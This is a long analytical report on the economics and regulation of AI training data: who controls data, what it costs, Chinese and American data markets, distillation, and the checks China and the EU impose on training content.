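The Sanders bill has a greater problem of this kind. A fee on words covers only what Americans use, but owning half of a company's shares would also give Americans half of its profits from customers in Europe, India and Brazil, even though the data was gathered worldwide. Other governments would have little to tax except the remainder.

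Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive because the data came from everywhere, but thinks national or regional funds are more realistic, with treaties that direct part of the money to global public goods. Governments have little reason to sign such a treaty if their own companies would pay most of the bill. He hopes cooperation on AI safety could lead to these treaties, since the same auditors might review both safety and data. Such treaties are a long way off, since the proposal with the most detailed legal text still lets the US Congress spend all the money at home.

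## Whether data rights make holders share or withhold

Most dividend plans pay the public without changing who controls the data, but China's registered rights and the EU's access rules do change who controls it, so they may affect how much data reaches AI developers. Economists disagree about what people and companies do with such control. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that companies hoard the data they own, while consumers who owned it would sell it widely. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues argue in *Too Much Data* (2022) that people sell too much data for too little, because each person's data also reveals things about others.

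### Why a company might hoard its data

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which many firms each make one product, such as a self-driving car. Every sale produces data as a free by-product. A firm with more data produces more with the same workers, and it can learn from other firms' customers as well as its own.

If 100 firms each generate one unit of data, and a firm's own data and other firms' data each have a weight of one half, a firm that learns only from its own customers has 0.5 units of useful data. If every firm uses all its own data and sells 13 percent of it to all the others, each has about 7 units. If every firm sells 49 percent and uses only 49 percent of its own, each has nearly 25. In the paper's main example, 1 percent more data raises output by 0.06 percent, so going from 7 units to 25 raises output by about 8 percent without any firm collecting more data.

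Each firm still has a reason to withhold data, because the more its competitors know about its product, the more likely a newcomer is to take its market. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm that sold all its data would face a risk of about 20 percent a year of losing its market this way, and that the risk grows with the square of the share it sells. For a firm worth $100 million, selling 13 percent of its data costs about $0.3 million a year in expected losses, and selling 49 percent costs $4.8 million. The firm would need about $4.5 million more a year from data sales to justify selling the larger share.

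The newcomer gains what the old firm loses, so this is not a loss to society as a whole. Consumers don't bear it either, and if they owned the data, they would weigh the price only against their privacy. The table gives the results in Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper, where the best outcome is the one a planner who cared about both output and privacy would choose.

| Who controls the data | Share the collecting firm uses | Share other firms get | Yearly chance that a firm loses its market | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
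|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (best outcome) | 56% | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

The figures vary between versions of the paper, but the ratio is stable. The American Economic Association (2020), summarizing the published article, reports that firms sell competitors 25 percent as much data as consumers would choose to sell.

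The result depends on consumers being unable to promise anyone exclusive access to their data. If they could, a carmaker would pay its drivers to sell to nobody else, and firms would hoard data again. Jones and Tonetti assume that the law forbids such contracts or that people cannot keep the promise. But in their column *Consumers should own their data*, they point out that people already give companies exclusive rights to their data as part of the exchange for Gmail and Tesla cars. A new right to sell would change little if every product's terms of service required the customer to give it up.

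The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Jones and Tonetti also assume that every firm can use every other firm's data equally well, but a bakery gains nothing from a carmaker's sensor readings. They concede that their model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, more naturally than a whole economy.

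They also chose the strength of the firms' fear instead of estimating it. Across a wide range of values, consumer control was usually better, and where company control was better, the difference was less than 1 percent. If the fear is weak enough, companies sell more data than would be best. The sale of highway toll records to the Bank of Shanghai fits this case, because the bank was not going to compete with the credit-data company that sold them.

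### Why people might sell too cheaply

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people already own their data. A platform makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer for their data and profits from predicting what they are like.

Suppose knowing everything about a person is worth $1,000 to the platform, and keeping it private is worth $1,200 to that person. Partial knowledge is worth a proportional share of each sum. A person's own data reveals half of what there is to know about them. Ana and Ben are very similar, with a correlation of 0.9, so Ana's data also reveals about 40 percent of what there is to know about Ben.

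If only Ana sells, she needs $600 to cover her loss of privacy. If Ben is selling too, the platform already knows a good deal about her and she has less left to protect. The price for each of them is then

p = v(2 − ρ²)² / [2(4 − ρ²)]

where v is the value of privacy, $1,200, and ρ is the correlation. The price comes to $266.

| | Neither sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each person | $0 | $266 |
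| Each person's loss of privacy | $0 | $752 |
| Each person's net result | $0 | −$486 |
| Platform's net result | $0 | $721 |
| Total | $0 | −$251 |

Ana sells because refusing would not help her. The sale of Ben's data alone causes her a $486 privacy loss, so she ends up $486 worse off whether she sells or not. Both would be better off if neither sold, but neither can bring that about alone. The platform pays $533 for both people's data, less than the $600 it would pay for one person's. It would buy from both unless they valued their privacy at more than about 2.8 times what the information was worth to the platform.

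Acemoglu and colleagues warn against inferring from the prices alone that Ana and Ben don't care much about privacy. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

The harm disappears if people value their privacy at less than $1,000, because the sale is then worthwhile overall, although the platform keeps most of the gain. The harm also disappears if the people who care most about privacy are unlike those willing to sell. The model therefore describes health records, location histories and private chats better than it describes public forum posts.

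Frontier developers mostly want general patterns in language and are less interested in predicting one person. The prices they pay for data can still fall, because a developer that can easily replace one programmer's answers has little reason to pay for them, just as a buyer offered two identical datasets has little reason to pay for both. A low price for one contribution is therefore no guide to the value of all of them together.

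### Selling, access and dividends

The effect of a right to sell data depends on who holds it. China's registration system gives the right mainly to companies that produced or lawfully obtained the data, and Jones and Tonetti expect companies with that right to hoard data. The EU's Data Act comes closer to consumer control by letting the user of a truck or machine choose who else receives its readings. Those readings reveal little about other people, but if patients could sell their genetic data, each sale would reveal something about their relatives.

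A duty to give access could make hoarded data available even if its holders don't want to sell. The Data Act bans using the data to build rival products, which directly addresses holders' fear of losing a market. One objection is that companies will collect less data if they have to share it. Jones and Tonetti list this drawback in slides from March 2020, and ask whether governments could limit the duty to specific cases, such as airplane safety data after a crash. Their model cannot show how large this effect would be, because it assumes firms get data free with every sale. A company that builds a test track or pays people to label images has more to lose if it must share the data.

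A duty to share personal data could also spread the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, since it would expose people who never agreed. They propose a trusted mediator that receives everyone's data and uses mathematics to remove whatever reveals information about those who refuse to share. In their model, this scheme always does at least as well as closing the market. But the mediator would need data from the people who refused in order to know what to remove, so they would still have to trust it with their data. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails without a fully reliable mediator.

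A dividend that pays everyone the same amount gives nobody a reason to release or withhold data. It also could not fully compensate Ana and Ben. Even if the government took the platform's entire $721 and split it between them, each would still be $125 worse off than if the market had never opened.

Taxing data sales could work better in their case, because a high enough tax would stop the trade. Where some sales are worthwhile, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a uniform tax may not help, because it would stop those too. A tax set separately for each person would be ideal, but officials would need to know how much each person values privacy. None of the four charges that politicians and researchers have proposed for AI companies falls on data purchases. Vincent's tax on unexplained capability would instead reward developers for buying licensed data. That would help if holders are hoarding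 data, but it would be a drawback if the data is personal and people are already selling it too cheaply.

### When many small rights block a dataset

Both models leave out the cost of reaching agreement. Jones and Tonetti assume that intermediaries bundle data from every firm at almost no expense, and the platform in *Too Much Data* can make each person a separate offer at no cost. Rights spread among many holders can stop anyone from assembling the data.

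In 1998, the law professor Michael Heller called this problem the tragedy of the anticommons. In Moscow after the Soviet Union collapsed, shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. Several agencies and companies each held some right over a shop, so any of them could prevent its use.

China's registration rules could produce the same result with merged data, because each company has a veto if they agreed no terms. Suppose that 20 manufacturers have merged their records and each is 95 percent likely to approve a sale. If they decide independently, all 20 will approve only 36 percent of the time. Price can also prevent a deal, even when each company asks for a modest amount. If the data is worth RMB 10 million to a developer and each company asks for RMB 1 million, the total is twice what the data is worth to the developer.

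Pre-training data is different because no single document is essential. If a tenth of website owners refuse, the developer loses roughly a tenth of the text, or somewhat more of the good text if the best sites are among them. The larger obstacle is the cost of finding owners and negotiating with them. The English web text behind K2-V2 alone would fill nearly 5 billion pages of 750 words. If finding each page's owner and agreeing a license cost $1 a page, the total would be almost $5 billion, before paying for the text itself. By industry estimates, all spending on training data in 2025 was just over twice that.

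Developers can reduce the cost of getting permission by dealing with publishers and platforms that control millions of pages, but then individual writers get nothing and large holders gain bargaining power. A compulsory license like the one proposed in India removes holders' right to refuse. The EU's health data regulation removes hospitals' right to refuse but lets individual patients opt out, which costs much less than asking each one for permission.

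### What companies in Zhejiang did with their data

The best evidence on what companies do with a data right comes from a 2025 survey in Zhejiang province, described by Huang and colleagues. In it, 171 registrants (16.3 percent) had made commercial use of their data. Of these, 75.4 percent had built their own products or services with it, 15.2 percent had licensed it, 7.6 percent had transferred it, and 14 percent had licensed and transferred it in a single arrangement. Respondents could give several answers.

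Those three answers come to about 26, 13 and 24 registrants. Some may have given more than one answer, so at most 63 of the 1,049, or 6 percent, had supplied their data to someone else in one of these ways. A few more had shared it within an alliance. Commercial use in the survey also includes recording data on a balance sheet, which can help a company borrow without anyone else using the data.

Jones and Tonetti predict that companies that own data will share little of it, and preventing imitation was one of the three main reasons companies gave for registering. But most registrants would have accepted low prices, which suggests another explanation, since a company that feared losing its market to a buyer should ask for much more than RMB 100,000. Few registrants had sold anything, so many probably lacked buyers, and the thin trade on the exchanges would make buyers harder to find.

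That reading is uncertain because the price question was hypothetical. A few registrants valued their data at more than RMB 5 million, some of them at more than RMB 30 million, and may well be hoarding it. Some may have had too little time to share their data, because the survey covered data registered between January and November 2025.

The sample is good. The researchers drew it at random within industries and districts, and 93.2 percent of the companies they contacted gave valid responses. But it covers only companies that chose to register, so it excludes any that kept their data entirely hidden.

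### Platforms, publishers and websites

China's largest platforms share even less. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share data with outside developers, who have to train on poorer sources. This matters more for Chinese than for English, because Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content by one count. The consultancy Sinolytics wrote in 2024 that the apps' owners, Tencent and ByteDance, could train on data from their own social networks, while small start-ups struggled to get any.

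Tencent and ByteDance develop AI models themselves, so their refusal fits the hoarding argument better than most of the Zhejiang answers do. A company that supplied its users' conversations to a competing developer would help build a product that could replace its own. But privacy law and the fear of angering users could produce the same refusal, and neither account shows which of these motives was behind it.

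Giving users the right to sell their WeChat messages would release some of this data, but it would also create the problem that Ana and Ben have, because every conversation includes at least one other person. Developers have found ways around the shortage that don't require anyone's consent to release old data. According to Sinolytics, ByteDance was reportedly paying people to hold conversations based on prepared prompts, and Alibaba was experimenting with synthetic data.

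Book publishers and the state also withhold material. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation that AI training on the book is forbidden. In 2024 the Chinese authorities restricted court documents to people working in the judicial system.

Website owners outside China have withdrawn data on a much larger scale. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains whose text appears in AI training collections. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt files to put about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection taken from Common Crawl, off limits. The share was at least 28 percent among C4's most important and actively maintained sources.

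These owners did not need a new property right to restrict crawlers. They used an old convention that lets them allow or refuse a crawler but not set a price, and many refused once the purpose of crawling changed. A site may close to crawlers in order to sell its archive, so developers who can pay may still get access. The restrictions do not erase copies that developers made earlier, so they mainly affect new text, and they work only if crawlers obey them.

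### Which incentives researchers have measured

Researchers have measured how much some holders share, but not why they hold back. The Zhejiang survey gives a sound estimate of how few registrants license their data, and the web audit shows how quickly site owners restricted crawlers. Fear of losing a market to rivals plausibly explains part of this behavior, but Jones and Tonetti assumed the strength of that fear rather than measuring it. The fall in prices that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is a theoretical result, and the low royalties in public data deals could equally reflect the bargaining power of the companies that aggregate the data.

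The effect of access duties on investment is the hardest to judge. The Data Act's access rules are still new, and manufacturers choose a vehicle's sensors years before it goes on sale, so any cut in data collection would appear slowly.

A direct test of hoarding would compare what a company charges a competitor with what it charges a buyer in another industry for the same data. If the company withholds data mainly because it fears rivals, it should charge the competitor much more or refuse to sell. If the main problem is a lack of buyers, both prices should be low and similar. China's exchanges and registrars may be able to run this test, because they already record sellers, buyers and licenses.

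## Who can afford to train a frontier model under each regime

Developers have to pay for data even when its holders agree to supply it, and the form of payment can matter as much as the amount. A price per token costs every buyer the same, while a levy on revenue costs a small company little until its revenue grows.

### A fixed price or a share of revenue

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer needs 15 trillion tokens for pre-training. Under one regime, the owners of the text charge $10 per million tokens. Under another, the government lets developers use the text without the owners' permission and takes 5 percent of the developers' revenue each year.

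| | Start-up with $20 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 15 trillion tokens | $150 million | $150 million |
| Purchase as a share of annual revenue | 750% | 0.3% |
| Levy of 5% for one year | $1 million | $2.5 billion |

The purchase would cost the start-up seven and a half years of revenue and the large company about one day's. The start-up would also have to raise the money before it had a model to sell, so its investors would lose all of it if the model failed. Under the levy, the start-up would owe nothing on a failed model. Even if its revenue doubled every year for five years, its levy over the six years would total only $63 million.

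A company with annual revenue of $3 billion would pay the same under either pricing scheme. Companies with more revenue would pay less under a fixed price and would face fewer new competitors. They can also reuse the same text for their next model, which spreads the cost further.

If the chips and electricity for a frontier model cost $1 billion, a $150 million data bill probably doesn't determine whether a start-up can compete. The same data bill is a much bigger obstacle for a developer with a cheap training run. Sellers could charge small buyers less, since another copy costs them almost nothing, but they would have to stop those buyers from passing the data on.

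If a government gave the same 15 trillion tokens of state data to five chosen companies, the saving would matter little to a large company. A chosen start-up would save more than it could earn in years, while a similar start-up that was left out would still owe $150 million. The officials who picked the five would in effect decide which small developers survive. They could avoid this by giving the data to everyone, because one company's use of data leaves no less for others.

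China's program mixes both approaches. The national catalogue is meant for developers in general, while the June 2026 plan relies on leading firms to build datasets and open them to smaller firms. Shanghai's vouchers pay out only after the purchase, so they are worth most to companies that already have cash. No public figures show which developers have received state data or what it saved them.

### What it would cost to pay the writers

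The invented price of $10 per million tokens is far below the cost of writing the text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

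That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $1,600 per million tokens. At this rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion, which is 160 times the price in the example and nearly half the large company's annual revenue.

For every model Kandpal and Raffel studied, the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, including the chips, the energy and, for some models, the engineers' pay. The text would have cost about 300 times as much as the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with an unusually cheap training run. Of ten organizations that train large models, eight would have had to spend more than 10 percent of their annual revenue on the text, and three would have had to spend more than all of it.

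The wage and speed assumptions make the estimate low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

However, the cost of writing a text again is a poor guide to what a developer should pay to use it. Most people who posted on the web had other reasons to write, and their posts remain available to everyone else after the training run. If ten developers split the cost of one newly written corpus, each would pay $2.4 billion. Kandpal and Raffel themselves raise another objection, that an engineer who learns from a blog post and earns a raise does not owe the blogger a share.

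Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is better evidence about who could pay than about what anyone is owed. If developers had to pay up front at anything near these rates, only the richest could train at today's scale. Kandpal and Raffel therefore suggest royalties, a percentage of what the model earns, for the same reason that the levy favors the start-up. Contributors would carry more of the risk, since they would receive nothing if the model earned no money.

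Developers could also buy less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite experiments in which training on the same data four times caused little loss of quality. If that held at frontier scale, a developer could buy 3.75 trillion tokens and train on them four times, cutting the $150 million bill to $37.5 million. Collections of public-domain and openly licensed text now range from hundreds of billions to trillions of words and cost nothing to license, but they cover different subjects from the ordinary web.

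### What data costs without a special regime

The United States has no data exchange, access right or dividend for AI training. Crawled text is free unless a court decides otherwise. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025 on the ground of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. It also reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted text is fair use.

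How a developer obtains its copies of works can matter more than the training itself. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, covers roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. For a book of 100,000 tokens, that is $30,000 per million tokens, 3,000 times the price in the invented example.

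Books cost far less when a developer buys and scans a copy, which the judge in the Anthropic case treated as fair use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic bought millions of physical books and destroyed them to scan them, under Project Panama. If each book cost $10 to buy and scan, the text would cost $100 per million tokens. Authors would receive nothing from second-hand copies.

A publisher's permission costs more. In November 2024, the Authors Guild described an offer from HarperCollins to license some of its authors' books for AI training for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. That is $50,000 per million tokens. A developer would pay that much only for a limited selection of good books or to remove legal risk.

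Platforms and news publishers sell access in larger bundles. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal put News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million. Either deal would cost more each year than the start-up in the example earns.

Fair use is the cheapest regime for a new developer as long as the developer wins in court. A $1.5 billion settlement equals 3 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 75 times annual revenue for a start-up with $20 million. The legal risk can also deter investors before anyone sues. Small developers can reduce that risk by avoiding pirated collections, but they cannot be sure how courts will treat the rest of their data.

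### The price of expert data

Post-training data has its own market, where prices depend little on the number of tokens. Much of the demand is now for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and is graded. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, a model has to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program compares the result with a correct table.

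*AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄 and 王, 2026) reports that Chinese developers pay RMB 1,000 to 3,000 ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions. A complete record of complex office work can sell for about RMB 10,000 ($1,500). One training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model fairly strong in a single field. At $150 to $440 each, 10,000 records cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

A start-up could afford to buy 10,000 records for one field, but a frontier developer needs records for many fields. 黄 and 王 describe a team that had divided its model's work into 80 to 90 fields. Buying 10,000 records for each of 80 fields would cost about $120 million to $350 million, and the developer would need new records for later models.

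Suppliers can lower the price of data by selling it to several customers, which spreads the cost of experts' time, grading rules and software. Data made for a single customer doesn't allow this saving, and wages set a floor under its price. Mercor's gross margin, for example, was only 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子.

Mercor has been looking for start-ups that closed or were bought, offering up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, Slack messages, emails and recorded video meetings, according to 财闻 (2026), in *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元*. Humanlaya, a Chinese supplier, wants companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, because their messages show how a whole organization worked. China's exchanges hope to trade this kind of company record, but private buyers are finding them without an exchange.

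Low data prices can be misleading. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) retells the case of a Beijing developer that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming answers at RMB 50 each. The main contractor subcontracted the work at RMB 30 an answer, the next contractor at RMB 12 to 15, and the students who wrote the answers received RMB 1.5 to 3. Buyers usually check only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so suppliers prepared the first 5 percent carefully and generated the rest with scripts.

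Large developers now test a supplier's data by training a model with and without it, and they permanently exclude suppliers whose data does not help. These tests use computing power, so a small developer must either pay testing costs that are high relative to its purchase or risk buying worthless data. Screening out bad data is therefore another fixed cost that favors large buyers.

### What Chinese developers buy from American firms

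The best-known estimate of Chinese purchases is that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Anna Tong reported it in Forbes on August 5, 2026. According to *The $500M Side Door*, an article about the Forbes report in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labeling entrepreneurs supplied the figure, basing it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Suppliers raising money have some reason to describe the market as large.

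Mercor earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, which would be roughly $25 million over a year. Another supplier, AfterQuery, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from them. Together that is 15 percent of the $500 million total, and the remaining $425 million would have to come from companies such as Surge AI that publish no comparable figure.

They may sell that much. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports that in November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese developers, though the evidence varied by company. But Z Finance puts China's entire budget for high-end training data at no more than RMB 2 billion, about $290 million. Both figures can be right only if Forbes's $500 million includes a good deal of ordinary labeling, and it does cover labeling in general.

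Chinese developers differ in how they buy data. A supplier told 黄 and 王 that DeepSeek has staff who specialize in buying data and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their outside purchases in 2026. The supplier said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold Moonshot environments that played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot may have bought a few important datasets and made the rest, but neither account is firm enough to confirm this.

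Some evidence suggests that small data purchases can help. Mercor reported in September that it had post-trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 specialist tasks. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. Complex records can sell for RMB 10,000 each in China, and at that price the training tasks would have cost under $3 million. However, Mercor was advertising its own product, and it did not say that Alibaba had paid for the work.

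American rivals disagree about whether anyone should sell this data to China. Scale AI walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of Scale AI and Micro1 have criticized Mercor's Chinese sales, and Mercor's chief executive denies helping customers copy American models. Data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that a ban would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest laboratories could build their own networks of experts. His argument depends on smaller developers sharing the cost of standard datasets with Chinese buyers, which seems plausible where suppliers sell the same package to both.

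A ban might also send buyers to suppliers in other countries. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves Chinese developers, Palazzolo reports for The Information.

### The shortage of Chinese text

Expert data does not solve the shortage of ordinary Chinese writing. The internet tracker W3Techs estimates that 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, compared with nearly half in English, 6 percent in Spanish and 5 percent in Japanese. This is a share of websites, so it does not measure the amount of text, and it leaves out what people write inside closed apps such as WeChat. According to Z Finance, AI-written copies of other articles fill much of the remaining open web.

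The shortage affects some abilities more than others. A Chinese developer can teach a model mathematics and programming from English sources, but Chinese law, regional speech and good Chinese prose are much harder to teach that way. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitize historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and dialects, which would help with these subjects. A single developer has little reason to pay for digitization if its competitors can use the result, so the work is a good candidate for state funding.

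Chinese developers disclose too little about their data sources to show how they cope. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of its pre-training data (14.8 trillion tokens) but not the sources. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including synthetic data from earlier Qwen models and text that a vision model extracted from scanned documents. Neither report mentions a data exchange or a state dataset, but neither names the developer's private suppliers either.

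### What developers use instead of buying

The cheapest substitute for expert data is often distillation, in which a developer sends questions to another company's stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Z Finance writes that many Chinese teams relied on distillation, and that it could quickly bring a model to 80 or 90 percent of the leaders' performance. The article does not explain how that was measured.

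Some Chinese data companies run large numbers of accounts on foreign AI services, collect the models' step-by-step reasoning, reformat it and sell it as advanced reasoning data. American developers have tightened their checks on accounts, and their terms of service generally forbid using their models' output to train competing ones. People in the industry told Z Finance that this trade will not last, because the developers who buy the data can produce it themselves.

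Distillation lowers the cost of catching up more than the cost of leading, because a model trained to imitate another has nothing left to copy once it matches it. Z Finance also blames distillation for China's lack of good suppliers of expert networks and carefully written grading rules. Few companies paid for these while copied answers were cheap, so the suppliers were missing when demand rose in 2026.

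A developer can also generate ordinary text with its own model. At Meta's price of $4.25 per million output tokens, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $64 million, less than half the price in the invented example. A developer running its own smaller model would pay only for the computing. Few buyers will pay much more than this for average web text, but buyers will still pay for facts and judgments that a model cannot generate, such as how an accountant resolved a difficult case.

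### Have exchanges made a difference at the frontier?

China's best models have come close to the frontier without any documented help from the exchanges. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

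Other estimates put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the gap at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of six to 18 months and adds that open developers have kept the gap stable on far smaller budgets.

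Whether a test is public or private matters because data suppliers sell practice material that closely resembles public tests, according to Z Finance. Spending on that data raises scores more than ability. The three-month estimate may therefore make the Chinese models look better than they are if it relies partly on public tests.

Whichever estimate is right, Chinese developers stayed months to about a year behind the leaders while the exchanges mostly sold other kinds of data. The developers evidently did not need the exchanges to get that far. The exchanges could matter later if distillation stops producing progress and developers need company records that they cannot buy privately.

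### Does EU data help European developers?

Unlike China's exchanges and American courts, the EU's Data Act limits the price for small buyers. A manufacturer that shares machine data with a small or medium-sized company can generally charge no more than the cost of making it available. The start-up in the example would probably qualify, so it could build a model for predicting breakdowns and pay less for the data than a larger rival would. The rule helps much less with a general model, because users still have to request the data machine by machine.

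The ban on gatekeepers receiving this data excludes a few of the largest platforms, but not every foreign AI company. Public text in European languages is useful to anyone who trains on it, including American companies with far more computing power than European developers.

Copyright law may leave European developers slightly worse off at home. EU law allows companies to copy text for commercial data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, whereas an American developer may be able to rely on fair use even if the rights holder objects. The AI Act narrows that difference by requiring providers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, wherever they trained the model.

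Europe's more realistic advantage is in industry. A developer that already works with German carmakers can learn what their data means and test a model in their factories. This advantage depends more on customers and trust than on a legal right to data, and a foreign company could build the same relationships over time.

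## What regulators can see and stop

Rules on who may sell or use data also create records, such as sales logs, permits and published summaries. A regulator worried about a dangerous model could use these records to learn what the developer trained it on. Officials could also refuse permission before the developer gets the data, before it starts training, or before it releases the model. China's data markets mostly give officials a say before the developer gets the data, and the EU's AI Act gives them one before release.

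### Sales logs and security agencies in China

China's exchanges hold the most detailed records of data sales. The Data Security Law requires them to keep records of their checks and of each transaction. These records can show which company bought a dataset, from whom and when, but not whether the buyer trained a model on the dataset, used it to test a finished model or never opened it.

The logs also miss most data trade, since the exchanges probably handled or recorded no more than a fifth of it by value in 2024. The national catalogue had listed only about 1 percent of the official high-quality datasets by August. The June 2026 plan calls for oversight of each dataset from collection to audit, as Hoffman reports, but this oversight does not cover the models trained on the data.

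Officials can refuse some sales in advance. The Data Twenty Measures, issued by the CCP Central Committee and State Council, call for a "negative checklist" of data that nobody may trade or that companies may trade only within strict limits. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Shanghai exchange's 2023 guidelines require companies to assess security risks and get regulators' consent before transferring "important data", an official category for sensitive records. A rule like this could stop an exchange from selling hazardous laboratory data, but officials would struggle to catch two companies that broke it in a private contract.

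Police and state security agencies have a broader power under the Data Security Law. They can demand data they need to protect national security or investigate crime, and the holder must cooperate. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not mention a court order. A company that refuses faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $7,400 to $74,000). That is trivial for a large developer, so officials' other powers over Chinese companies probably do more to make them comply.

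Hoffman points out that this duty covers the exchanges. It also covers every other organization in China, including a developer that bought its data privately. The exchanges mainly make the power easier to use, because an agency must know that a dataset exists and who has it before it can demand a copy.

### What Chinese training data may contain

China also regulates the content of training data. In August 2025 the national committee for data standards listed five qualities of a high-quality dataset: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. Datasets for training AI must not contain material that is discriminatory, infringes other people's rights or violates socialist core values, the Communist Party's official list of values such as patriotism and harmony. A dataset that fails to meet the standards may lose its official label, but the standards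 alone do not stop a developer from training on it.

China regulates generative AI services more strictly if they are open to the public. Since August 2023, developers of these services have had to use training data from lawful sources. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety and governance, cites this requirement as an early example of governing data. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

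The national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for these assessments in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 tests, a developer samples each source and must reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces from the whole collection, and 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and 98 percent of that must pass.

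Developers must also keep proof of where the data came from. They need a license for an open dataset, a contract for a purchased one, records of their own crawling, and users' authorization to train on what they type. These records cover crawled pages and private purchases, which the exchange logs leave out, but they stay with the developer and officials see them only if they ask.

The tests would probably miss a small dangerous dataset. Suppose a developer adds 100 million tokens of material on engineering viruses, about as much text as 1,000 books, to a collection of 10 trillion tokens, so that it makes up one part in 100,000 of the total. If all the pieces are the same length, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 4 percent chance of including any of this material. Software would examine about a tenth of the material but would flag it only if somebody had thought to look for this subject,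 and a collection can pass with 2 percent flagged.

The same checks and records serve safety, censorship and surveillance. A filter for illegal content can remove instructions for making a nerve agent along with criticism of the party. An identity check can keep pathogen data from an anonymous buyer, and can also let state security see which researcher bought location records. The June 2026 plan includes datasets for policing and social credit, and Hoffman expects them to make both systems more effective.

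Any government needs records to control dangerous data, as supporters of the Chinese approach could point out. Legal limits on how officials may use those records separate safety oversight from surveillance. Under the Data Twenty Measures, agencies that obtain company data must respect restrictions on its use, but a company has little chance of enforcing this against state security agencies.

### What the EU's training summaries leave out

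In the EU, the main record is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different levels of detail for different data sources.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the "large" ones, with links where available, and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
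| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and the type of content, such as text or video | Who supplied it, how much and at what price |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names of all the others |
| Pages it crawled | Crawlers used, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by volume | Individual pages and the other domains |
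| Users' activity | Whether it trained on this, and which products the data came from | How much it used |
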